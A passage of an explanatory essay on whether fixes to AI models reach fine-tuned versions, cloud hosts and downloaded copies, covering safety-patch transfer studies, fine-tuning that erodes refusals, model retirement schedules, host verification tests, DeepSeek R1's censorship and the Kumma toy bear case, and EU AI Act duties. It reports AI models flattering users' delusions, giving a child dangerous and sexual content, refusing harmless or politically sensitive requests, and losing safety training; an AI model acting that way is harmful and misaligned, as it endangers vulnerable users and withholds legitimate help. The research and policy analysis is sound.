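Starting from the old adapter also saved time. On a large dataset of sentence pairs, training a new adapter from scratch took about 71 hours to reach 91% accuracy, while Xu and colleagues' method, which combines the old adapter with the update and then trains further, took 8 hours.

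### Carrying over a behavior instead of a skill

The experiments so far measured knowledge and skill. The best evidence on behavior comes from attempts to restore refusals of harmful requests in models that lost them through fine-tuning. Several methods do this by adding a weight change taken from other models. *LSSF* (2026), for example, extracts a small part of the difference between a model's weights with and without safety training, and adds it to the fine-tuned model. *EnchTable* (2025) adds a similar difference, scaled to limit the damage to the model's performance on its task.

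Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested whether one such patch could serve many fine-tuned models. They made the patch once, from a small Llama model with safety training, and attached it to eight other versions of that model from a public website. These versions scored an average of 4.9 points below the safety-trained model on safety, and the patch raised their scores by an average of 8.5 points. It hardly changed their general ability or how often they refused harmless requests. The patch also improved safety in Alibaba's Qwen models, but with a sharper trade-off against those two measures.

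*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical, legal and financial models, compared two sources for the correction. For a medical version of Llama 2, a correction derived from the original model cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%, while one derived from the medical model itself cut it only to 25%. This supports deriving the correction from the provider's original model. The medical model already refused plain harmful requests, so the benefit was in resisting attacks.

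Lowet and Kurzeja found that adapters trained on a base model still worked when moved unchanged to the post-trained version. They had trained the adapters on examples of ethical conduct, which is a broader behavior than refusal. The adapters made the model more resistant to misuse, but also raised its refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. A support bot with that side effect could annoy many ordinary customers.

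Together, these results make it likely that a correction can often be transferred between closely related models. They are weaker evidence for fixes such as removing flattery or a verbal habit. Refusal may be unusually easy to transfer, because researchers can capture much of it in a single direction in the model's internal activity. None of these studies tested transferring a provider's fix from a deployed model to a customer's fine-tuned version.

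### Customers of closed models cannot do the sum

Computing $\delta$ requires the base model's weights from before and after the correction, and OpenAI's fine-tuning customers have neither. They upload examples, OpenAI trains the model, and they get back a model name to use in their requests. They don't receive $\Delta$ either, so they can't add it to another model.

The provider has all three sets of numbers and could do the addition for its customers. If it stores their changes as adapters, it would only have to attach each one to the corrected base. But it should let each customer test the combined model before switching, because the newsgroup result shows that a bot that sorted messages well could suddenly get most of them wrong.

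If the developer publishes the corrected weights and keeps the architecture the same, users of open-weight models can update their fine-tuned copies themselves. They can download both versions of the base model, subtract the original weights from the corrected ones, and add the difference to the fine-tuned copy.

### Fine-tuning can undo the fix

A customer who fine-tunes again from the corrected base gets $\theta_0 + \delta + \Delta'$, but the new update $\Delta'$ may reverse part of the fix $\delta$. The dishwasher company could start from a base that agrees with 4% of wrong diagnoses and end up with a bot that agrees with 15%.

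Training examples are one way this can happen. OpenAI's guide suggests collecting good answers from a large model and using them to train a smaller one. If the company did this before the fix, some of those answers may show the large model agreeing with wrong diagnoses. Training the corrected base on them would teach it the habit again, much as OpenAI's own training data passed on the goblins. Customers should search old examples for the fault before reusing them.

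Fine-tuning can also weaken a behavior that has nothing to do with the training examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on ordinary, harmless data could make it more willing to answer harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists this study among several that found the same effect with standard training datasets.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could still severely weaken a model's refusals while its general ability declined only mildly. A customer who tested only the bot's usefulness would probably miss the change. They also found that a few safety examples could restore the refusals, which suggests that the model had kept the underlying knowledge. It therefore makes sense to mix examples of the corrected behavior into the customer's training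 data.

Closed models have the same weakness. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined versions of GPT-4o mini that researchers had fine-tuned on ordinary data. These models still refused many harmful requests, but the answers they did give could be more toxic. One version produced a violent threat and a sexual insult of kinds the researchers had not seen from the base model. A test that only counts refusals would have missed this increase in toxicity.

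Results for medical models show how much the effect varies:

- *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two sizes of Qwen3 with medical versions of the same models. The smaller model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 and the larger one's from 6.40 to 4.85. The larger medical model was therefore less safe than the smaller model without medical training.
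- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. Models named Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe, while UltraMedical consistently became safer.

Han and Takahashi's results also varied, from a loss of 14.2 points on safety to a gain of 6.2. Their average loss of 4.9 points slightly overstates the effect of fine-tuning, because one of the eight models is the original Llama before safety training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and one model accounts for about two-thirds of the net loss. An average is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular bot has kept its fix, and the customer has to test that bot.

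Customers can reduce the risk by training on fewer, better-chosen examples. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) selects examples that should teach the task with little effect on other behavior. In tests on five models, training on a selected 15% of the examples changed unrelated behavior 31% to 60% less than training on all of them. Part of that reduction probably comes from training on less data, and another selection method did better on three of the five models.

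OpenAI tests each new fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, violence and instructions for self-harm, and blocks the model if too many answers in a category fail. This can catch a serious loss of safety training. No category covers flattery or agreement with a wrong diagnosis, so the dishwasher bot would pass no matter how often it recommended a new pump.

### OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning

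In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called fine-tuning one of the features developers had requested most. The company is now closing the service in three steps.

| Date | Who loses the ability to start a training job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
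| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers |

Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI shuts down their base models. A customer who posted OpenAI's email on its forum, under the title *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that the change was meant to save money and complained that it hurt the main appeal of OpenAI's services.

Most of these customers would now gain little from training again. OpenAI's guide lists only three models for supervised fine-tuning, all from the GPT-4.1 family. The smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, was due to shut down on October 23, 2026, and the other two will shut down on January 14, 2027. A bot trained on the last permitted day would run for eight days. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o also shut down on January 14, although Microsoft supports them for longer on its own servers.

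OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both. Customers almost certainly can't fine-tune it. OpenAI's guide does not list it, its *GPT-5.6 Luna* marks fine-tuning as "Not supported" for the earlier model in the same line, and its *GPT-6 Astra* does the same for a larger model. After January 6, nobody will be able to start a self-serve training job on any OpenAI model. To get a fix that exists only in newer weights, these customers have to give up their fine-tuned model.

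Customers can recover some of what they lose by moving their training examples into the prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna accepts about a million tokens at once and costs $0.20 per million input tokens. A hundred support chats of 400 tokens each would add 40,000 tokens to every request, or 0.8 cents. Text that OpenAI's servers have cached from an earlier request costs a tenth as much. For a bot that answers 100,000 messages a month, the examples would cost between $80 and $800 a month, depending on caching. The company would still have to check that the bot works as well as before, because putting examples in a prompt doesn't always have the same effect as training on them.

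Some customers have already faced this move. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on October 23, 2026, and named a replacement base model for each. The replacement for fine-tuned GPT-4 was GPT-5.5, so a company that followed the advice gained several years of fixes but also moved to the model that kept mentioning goblins. The replacement for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano was GPT-5.4 nano, which OpenAI will shut down on April 1, 2027, just over five months later.

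## Does a fix reach other companies' servers and downloaded copies?

A fix to the developer's chat app does not automatically reach other companies' servers or downloaded copies of the model. A cloud host chooses which versions of the model to offer and which filters to run, unless its agreement with the developer specifies them. The owner of a downloaded copy makes all of these choices and also decides whether to look for a fix.

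### Filters on the big clouds

Microsoft puts its own filters around the OpenAI models on its cloud. By default they check prompts and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, with the threshold set at medium severity. If they block something, the customer's software gets an error. Another filter looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. Customers can change all these settings.

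Microsoft has its own filters, so improving ChatGPT's does not protect Microsoft's customers. Improving Microsoft's filters can protect users of both old and new versions of the model. However, the default filter categories do not include flattery, so an answer like GPT-4o's praise for a user's paranoid delusions could pass all of them.

AWS describes several layers of protection on Amazon Bedrock: the refusals the developer trained into the model, the developer's rules for acceptable use, and Amazon's own abuse detection. Some of that detection happens after the user has the answer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models, but not the open-weight gpt-oss models, for up to 30 days so that automated systems can check it offline. It keeps all traffic from Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days.

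Bedrock customers can set up Guardrails, an optional set of filters, to block bad answers. AWS lets customers apply Guardrails to models that run elsewhere, including OpenAI's and Google's. A business that uses one model through two hosts could write a filter once and use it with both, which it could not do with a filter built into a chat app.

### When a cloud customer gets new weights

Microsoft doesn't change the weights of a model on its cloud once the model leaves the preview stage. When Microsoft finds security holes, it patches the software that runs the model, and it states that these patches don't affect the model's outputs. A behavior fix that changes the weights therefore has to come as a new version of the model.

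Customers with standard deployments can choose to move when Microsoft names a new default version, to move only when their current version retires, or never to move, in which case their deployment stops working at retirement. Customers who pay for reserved capacity always have to move by hand.

Customers who left automatic upgrades on get newer weights when a model is retired. On March 31, 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o for standard deployments and moved those deployments to GPT-5.1. OpenAI's own API would have returned errors until somebody changed the model name. But an automatic upgrade replaces the whole model, so these customers got GPT-5.1's faults in place of GPT-4o's. GPT-5.1 was the model in which the goblins first appeared.

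AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026, warns that Amazon will not migrate users automatically and that requests fail after a model's end date.

Google trains and hosts Gemini, so it can fix the model on its own cloud without involving another company. Google Cloud offers Gemini aliases that automatically point to the latest stable version.

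### Old Claude models last longer on some clouds

The table compares the dates when three Claude models left Anthropic's API with the dates Google Cloud (in *Partner model deprecations*) and AWS set for their own services. AWS's dates for Bedrock vary by region, so the last column gives the latest date AWS listed.

| Model | Anthropic's API | Google-run service | Bedrock, latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
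| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 28, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | November 13, 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 19, 2026 | May 11, 2026 | November 13, 2026 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | April 20, 2026 | August 23, 2026 | November 27, 2026 |

Bedrock offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet for over a year after Anthropic retired it. Claude 3 Sonnet stayed on Bedrock in Canada even longer, until November 27, 2026, more than 16 months after it left Anthropic's API in July 2025. Hosts can also drop a model early. Google planned to shut down Claude 3 Opus on August 1, 2025, five months before Anthropic did.

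The same thing is happening now with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic retired it on November 30, 2026, but Bedrock will keep it for another 129 days, until April 8, 2027. If someone finds a serious fault in the model this month, Anthropic can't fix it by changing its own API, because nobody uses the model there anymore. It also can't install new weights on Bedrock without Amazon's help.

Anthropic has some influence over how many people stay on an old model. Bedrock's rules allow a provider to raise a model's price in the last months before its end date, a period that starts on January 8 for Sonnet 4.5. New customers can't start using the model, and existing ones may lose access after 15 days of inactivity.

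Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through the Claude API, but it tells customers on cloud platforms to check which retirement dates apply to them rather than rely on an email.

A contract can make a host retire a model on the developer's schedule. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, Bedrock offers OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on OpenAI's terms, including its notice periods and its right to retire a model faster for safety reasons. So if OpenAI shut the model down because of a dangerous fault, the shutdown should apply on Bedrock too.

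### Fine-tuned GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud

Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o can keep their models much longer with Microsoft than with OpenAI. The table shows both companies' schedules for the August 2024 version.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2026 | The base model on Microsoft's cloud |
| January 14, 2027 | The base model and its fine-tuned versions at OpenAI |
| April 1, 2027, at the earliest | Training of new fine-tuned versions by Microsoft's existing customers |
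| October 1, 2027 | Fine-tuned versions on Microsoft's cloud |

Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o can run for 260 days longer at Microsoft than at OpenAI. Microsoft's customers lost access to the original model first, so some of them can now use their own fine-tuned version but not the original.

When Microsoft first announced extended support, it explained that "not everyone has the bandwidth to retrain and evaluate" before a model retires (Microsoft). In February 2026 it planned to end that support on March 31, 2027, but it has since added six months. It tells customers that it can't extend retirement dates individually.

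The extension doesn't help most customers whose models are at OpenAI. They don't have the weights, so they can't copy a fine-tuned model to Microsoft. They would have to upload their examples there and train again, which only existing customers can still do. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February post on Microsoft's blog, gave March 31, 2026 as the deadline for becoming one. The post mentions hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens, so considerable use of these old weights could continue.

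By October 2027, the base weights under these models will be more than three years old. OpenAI will have little reason to look for faults in them after it shuts down the models on its own service in January. While training is still available, a customer who finds a fault can train the model again on better examples. After that, the customer can change only the system prompt and the filters. Microsoft can also retire a model at short notice if it finds a security or compliance problem, which would end the bad behavior but also stop the customer's product from working.

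### Each host of an open-weight model sets it up differently

Anyone can host an open-weight model whose license allows it, without asking the developer. Each host picks a version, decides how to format messages and may add its own system prompt and filters. OpenAI, for example, trained its gpt-oss models on a particular message format and warns that using it properly is critical to getting the best results. The host's software should delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and the system prompt sets how long the model should reason.

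In August 2025, Willison wrote about a comparison of hosts running gpt-oss-120b by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On a set of competition math problems, several hosts scored 93.3%, while Amazon scored 83.3% and Microsoft 80.0%. A Microsoft employee explained that the company's servers had been running old software that ignored the customer's reasoning setting and used "medium" for every request. In OpenAI's own tests on the same problems, the model scored 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, which supports this explanation. The weights had no fault, and Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers, which OpenAI could not have done.

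Hosts also choose how many bits to use to store each weight. Using fewer bits makes the model cheaper to run but rounds the weights. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss-120b's weights at 4.25 bits each, so the model takes up 61 gibibytes instead of the 218 it would need at the more usual 16 bits. OpenAI did the later stages of training at this lower bit count, so people download the model as it was trained. A host that rounds another developer's model after training may be serving weights that the developer never tested.

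Rounding can remove part of a fix. Suppose a correction lowers one weight from 0.507 to 0.495, and the host rounds every weight to the nearest 0.02. Both values become 0.50, so the correction to that weight is lost. A fix usually changes many weights, and some changes will be large enough to survive, so the behavior it corrected may come back only partly or not at all.

One cloud can even offer the same model in two ways. Microsoft's June 2026 schedule listed gpt-oss-120b both as a regular service with no end date and as a preview from the hosting company Fireworks that would retire on July 1. It also listed two versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China. Microsoft planned to retire the May 2025 update on July 13, a month before the original.

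### Testing which model a host is serving

A customer who doubts that a host is serving the expected weights can compare the host's answers with those from a copy they run themselves. Because a model samples its answers at random, the two sets can differ even if the weights are the same, so the customer has to test whether both could have come from the same probability distribution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing*. It uses a measure of how similar two answers are, $k$, which can be as simple as counting the positions where their characters match. If $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the reference copy, and $z$ and $z'$ are two from the host, the difference between the distributions is

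$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)]$$

This is the squared maximum mean discrepancy. The first two terms measure how similar each source's answers are to one another, and the last measures how similar they are to the other source's answers. $D$ is zero if the distributions are identical.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and let $k$ be 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. The reference copy outputs "yes" 70% of the time, and the host's model does so 50% of the time. Two reference answers then match with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, and two host answers match with probability $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.50$. A reference answer and a host answer match with probability $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.50$. So $D = 0.58 + 0.50 - 2 \times 0.50 = 0.08$.

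With a limited number of answers, $D$ will rarely be exactly zero even if the host is honest. To allow for this, the customer can mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two piles and recalculate $D$. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how large $D$ tends to be by chance. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the host is probably serving something different.

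The researchers tried the test on models they had deliberately altered, for example by lowering the precision. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services hosting four Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had published. If all 31 had been using the published weights, a test at the 5% level would have flagged only one or two by chance, so most of these differences were probably real. Hosts have replaced their models and software since then, so the result can't be used to judge any particular host today.

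Developers now also check the companies that host their models. In September 2025, Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K2, published software that sends the same requests to different hosts of the model and compares how reliably each one calls outside tools. The first results differed widely between hosts. Customers need reliable tool calls, but a host could pass this test and still lack a fix to the model's behavior.

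Gao and colleagues' test has the same limitation if the prompts are unrelated to the fault. Suppose a developer publishes corrected weights that agree with a customer's wrong diagnosis 4% of the time, down from 20%. The two versions might be almost impossible to tell apart on questions about history. But if the customer asks each version about a broken dishwasher 50 times, the expected gap of 16 percentage points is about 2.5 standard errors, which is usually enough to notice.

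A customer who can run both the old and the new weights can compare the host's answers with those from each version. If the host's answers match the new version's and differ from the old one's, the host has probably installed the fix. This doesn't work for closed models, because the customer has no copy to compare against.

### Downloaded copies

OpenAI does not offer the gpt-oss models in ChatGPT, its API or any other product of its own, so every user gets them through a host or a downloaded copy. The smaller model can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. People can report a harmful answer through an online form, but the report can't change the copy that gave the answer.

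OpenAI can't add protections to these copies or revoke access to them, so it had to rely on precautions it took before the release. It filtered dangerous biology material out of the training data, and this filtering applies to every copy. It also fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what attackers might achieve. The fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability as defined in OpenAI's safety policy.

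OpenAI has also published gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that work as filters. The owner writes a policy in plain language, and the model checks text against it. If a new kind of fault appears, the owner can add a sentence to the policy without training anything. OpenAI can't make that change for them, but it could publish suggested wording.

A developer can also publish corrected weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Some users will receive them automatically, because the site's standard software normally fetches the newest files under a model's name when it can connect to the internet, unless the user has specified a fixed revision. The correction doesn't reach copies on offline computers, or copies that someone has converted to another format or uploaded under another name.

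### How long do old versions stay in use?

Nobody can count the downloaded copies still in use, because running the weights sends no data back to the developer. Hugging Face counts downloads, but one download may serve a million people or none, and automated systems often fetch the same files repeatedly.

The schedules of large hosts give some idea. The table shows when two clouds planned to stop offering certain open-weight models.

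| Model | Microsoft | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | June 13, 2026 | March 30, 2027 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | July 13, 2026 | March 30, 2027 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | August 13, 2026 | March 30, 2027 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | No date set | March 30, 2027 |

Bedrock will also keep Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 until March 30, 2027, almost three years after Mistral published version 0.3 in May 2024. We can't tell from these dates how many customers use the older versions, but Amazon would have little reason to keep paying for a service with no customers. People who run their own copies face no end date, so some of them probably keep old versions for even longer.

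Many people also use models derived from the original. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced fine-tuned models back to the ones they came from. Some of the family trees were very large and included fine-tuned models that other people had fine-tuned again. They compared the models' descriptions and technical details but did not test their behavior, so the study can't show how many descendants inherited a given fault.

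The share of models that get a fix shrinks quickly at each level down such a tree. Suppose a developer corrects the original model, and at each level 20% of the people whose parent model has been fixed rebuild theirs from the corrected weights. The fix then reaches 20% of the direct descendants, 4% of the models one level down, and under 1% at the next. Adding the correction directly to a derived model might spare its maintainers the retraining, but they would still have to hear about the fix and test the result.

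### DeepSeek's filter stayed in the app

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 and offered the model in its own app at the same time. The app avoided subjects politically sensitive in China, where the law forbids AI services from producing content that threatens state power or national unity. Technically, this avoidance works like any other behavior fix, though critics call it censorship.

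Wired's *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (2025) distinguished censorship in DeepSeek's app from censorship in the R1 model itself. When reporters asked the app how China treats journalists who cover sensitive topics, R1 began a detailed answer that mentioned censorship and detentions. The answer then vanished, and a message suggested talking about math or coding instead. R1 had already written the text, so something outside the model must have removed it. That filter doesn't come with the weights, so people who ran R1 on other servers didn't have it.

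Copies of R1 running outside DeepSeek's own service still had the behavior that DeepSeek had trained into the model. Wired ran a version of R1 on its own computer and asked about the most important events of the 20th century. The model's reasoning included a plan to emphasize the Communist Party's leadership and avoid sensitive events such as the Cultural Revolution. In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh and colleagues collected a large set of prompts that R1 refused and other models answered, and concluded that DeepSeek's training choices had probably caused the refusals.

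In the earlier notation, the user of the app sees $f(x, y)$, while someone with only the weights sees $y$. Let $r$ be the chance that the model itself avoids a sensitive question, and $b$ the chance that the filter deletes an answer the model does give. The user gets an answer with probability

$$(1 - r)(1 - b)$$

As an invented example, if $r$ is 60% and $b$ is 90%, an app user gets an answer 4% of the time, and someone running the weights without the filter gets one 40% of the time. The other 60% of questions still go unanswered until someone changes the weights. A test of the app alone would show only the 4%, which many combinations of $r$ and $b$ could produce.

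The trained behavior spread beyond R1's weights. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models, including one based on Meta's Llama 3.3. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and colleagues (2025) examined that model and found patterns suggesting it had learned R1's politically approved answers. Because Llama is an American model, the habit most likely came from R1's answers, much as the goblin habit passed from one OpenAI model to the next.

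The vanishing answers were easy to interpret because users could watch the text appear and then disappear. It is harder to tell which part explains the other differences between DeepSeek's channels, such as their very different rates of moral sycophancy.

### What owners of downloaded copies gain

In February 2025, four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had trained further to answer questions R1 refused about topics censored in China. Human experts identified about 300 such topics, and Perplexity built a training set of 40,000 prompts in several languages. It published the new weights, so other people could use the correction without waiting for DeepSeek or repeating the work.

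Few owners could afford a project of that size for a model as large as R1. A few hundred examples and a rented chip might be enough to fix a narrower fault in a smaller model. Owners can also change behavior that the developer considers right, as Perplexity did. A customer of a closed model could ask for such a change, but the developer wouldn't have to make it.

Perplexity's correction also shows how a host can accidentally undo a fix. Rager and colleagues tested the smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. At full precision it answered freely, but when they ran it with rounded weights, they again found refusals that followed the Communist Party's line. Perplexity's training had apparently left some of the old behavior in place, and the rounding brought it back. Anyone who downloads a corrected model should therefore test it at the precision they will use.

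Owners of downloaded copies also avoid updates they don't want. A developer can't make their model sycophantic overnight, as OpenAI did to GPT-4o in April 2025, or shut it down at the end of a notice period. This is especially useful to researchers, who need to repeat experiments on the same model. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose this ability when it retires a model, and hopes to make its past models available again at some point.

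## Who should protect the users whom an app-only fix leaves out?

The provider and its customers should share the job. A provider that finds a fault in its weights should tell every customer and offer a corrected version, because customers can't change the weights and may not know about the fault. Each customer should handle the risks specific to its own product and users. EU law divides duties along similar lines, but it does little to ensure that a fix in one channel reaches the others.

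### Reasons to leave API customers alone

API customers write their own instructions, so a provider that added its chat app's prompt to their requests would be changing products it knows little about. The prompt could also make the model behave worse. In Wang and colleagues' API tests, a copied app prompt tripled Gemini 3 Flash's moral sycophancy. These are good reasons not to impose a prompt, but the provider should still fix a fault in the weights, since no customer chose that fault.

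Customers also need stable behavior. A company that has spent weeks testing its product doesn't want the model to change without warning, and customers who stayed on dated snapshots of GPT-4o avoided the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users. But if customers had been able to freeze gpt-5-chat-latest in August 2025, those who did would have missed its large improvement in handling users with delusions. Customers should therefore be able to decide when to change versions, but they need to know what behavior they are keeping if they stay.

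Another argument is that API customers serve different people than the chat app does. Google used this argument in response to criticism of Gemini's election errors, saying that people normally use Gemini through its app or website. The difference can also justify more protection, since some products built on an API are for children.

The strongest argument is that a rule suited to a public chatbot can break a professional tool. Lawmakers faced this problem when they wrote the EU's ban on AI systems that undress people in pictures. A simple nudity filter would block anatomical simulations and mammograms. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which contains the lawmakers' official explanation, lists both among the uses that the ban does not cover if the person shown has consented.

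Suppose that a share $p$ of the answers a filter blocks in some product really are harmful. Let $H$ be the harm avoided by blocking one of those, and $L$ the loss from blocking a useful answer. The filter does more good than harm if

$$pH > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{H+L}$$

If allowing a harmful answer does nine times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the filter is worth having wherever more than 10% of the answers it blocks are harmful. That share might be 50% in a public image app but 0.1% in software for breast surgeons, where the same filter on the same model would do far more harm than good.

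This applies to broad filters, which treat a surgeon and a stalker the same way, but not to a fix for behavior that hardly anyone wants, such as praising a user's paranoid delusions.

### Reasons to extend the fix

People who use a product built on another company's model often don't know which model it is. A parent who reads that OpenAI has made ChatGPT safer can't tell whether this affects their child's toy, and can't easily switch the toy to a different model. The company that built the product chose the model and agreed to the provider's terms, but the person at risk did neither.

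Small developers may not know that anyone has found a fault, because few providers explicitly flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. If 5,000 small developers each spent a day looking for a fault the provider had already found, that would total more than 20 years of working time, most of which the provider could save them by sending one email about the fault.

Only the provider can change a closed model's weights, but a customer may still be able to make a product safe with a prompt, a filter or a different model. All three arguments apply to some degree to a teddy bear that went on sale in 2025.

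### Kumma, the talking bear

Kumma was a plush bear with a built-in chatbot, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on GPT-4o, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*. Murray, Cross and colleagues tested AI toys for the American consumer group PIRG and published the results in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* in November 2025.

PIRG examined four AI toys and found that Kumma, a teddy bear, had very few guardrails. Combs (2025) reported that in conversations of more than ten minutes, the bear gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in depth. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line* adds that it also gave advice on where to find knives, pills and plastic bags.

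A toymaker that asks its bear only a few questions could miss the worst answers, because a model can behave fairly well early in a conversation and much worse later, as GPT-4o in ChatGPT did in the delusion tests.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out. It told reporters the suspension was "for violating our policies", according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling Kumma, ran an internal safety audit and changed the bear, which was on sale again by December. PIRG retested it and found that it no longer taught children to light matches or talked about sexual kinks, as *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported.

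ChatGPT already had parental controls by then, but they work through a teenager's own ChatGPT account. A child talking to a toy bear has no such account, so the child's protection came from the refusals trained into GPT-4o, any checks OpenAI ran on API traffic, and whatever FoloToy had added. PIRG found that toy companies add guardrails to make their products more suitable for children than ordinary ChatGPT, but that these vary in how well they work.

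FoloToy chose the bear's instructions, but the children using it had no say in them and needed more protection than ChatGPT's usual adult users. The case is therefore a reason not to leave customers alone merely because they write their own prompts. It also weakens the argument that only the provider can help, since the bear improved within weeks. FoloToy could have achieved this with a new prompt, a filter or another model, without changing GPT-4o's weights.

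### Terms of use as a remedy

A provider can act faster by suspending a customer than by retraining a model. If a toy depends on the provider's servers, a suspension can stop every unit from answering, including those already sold, whereas a recall of an ordinary toy depends on parents returning it. The threat of losing access also gives a customer a strong reason to fix its product.

But a suspension doesn't correct the model, so it does nothing for the users of other toys that run on the same weights. It also depends on somebody finding the problem. Suppose 200 toys use a model and 20 of them give dangerous answers. If a consumer group tests four toys at random, it will find an average of 0.4 dangerous ones, so suspending their makers will remove an average of 2% of the dangerous toys. A suspended company can also switch to another provider or to a downloaded model, which nobody can suspend.

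The moderation scores that OpenAI added to its API in June 2026 would help a toymaker, and so would a gpt-oss-safeguard model with a policy written for young children, but each helps only if the toymaker thinks to use it.

### What EU law asks of each company

The EU's AI Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, the finished product built around a model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current Act, including its definitions. A provider is a company that develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or organization that uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

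OpenAI is therefore the provider of both the GPT-4o model and the ChatGPT system. If FoloToy sold Kumma in the EU, it would be the provider of the bear's AI system. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the company that made the model keeps the duties for the model, and the company that builds on it takes on the duties for the system.

Under Article 53, a model's provider must give companies that build on it documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, and keep that documentation up to date. It should arguably include any serious fault the provider knows about. But a small developer may never reread the documentation after launch, and the article doesn't require the provider to copy a fix from its app to its API.

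Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The Act defines these risks as ones that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. Flattery that feeds delusions in millions of conversations could have a large enough impact, but it is hard to call specific to advanced capabilities, since older models flatter people too.

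The clearest duty to warn applies to "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, the original provider must then tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and a dishwasher company's support bot will probably never fall under them.

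### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A customer who fine-tunes a model usually doesn't become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the customer's duties cover only the modification. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says that customers who can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original took can use fixed thresholds instead.

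A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens is $C \approx 6ND$. Fine-tuning leaves $N$ the same, so a customer who trains on $D'$ tokens passes the threshold when

$$6ND' > \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 6ND, \quad \text{or} \quad D' > \tfrac{1}{3}D$$

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. The dishwasher company's 2,000 support chats, at 400 tokens each and with three passes through the data, come to 2.4 million tokens, or about a two-millionth of the threshold.

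The rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it depends on the size of the training run, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behavior changed. Guo and colleagues severely weakened a model's refusals with 100 harmless examples. Someone could do the same by accident and publish the result, and the rule would not make them responsible for it as a model provider. If they put a finished product on the market, they would still have the duties of a system provider.

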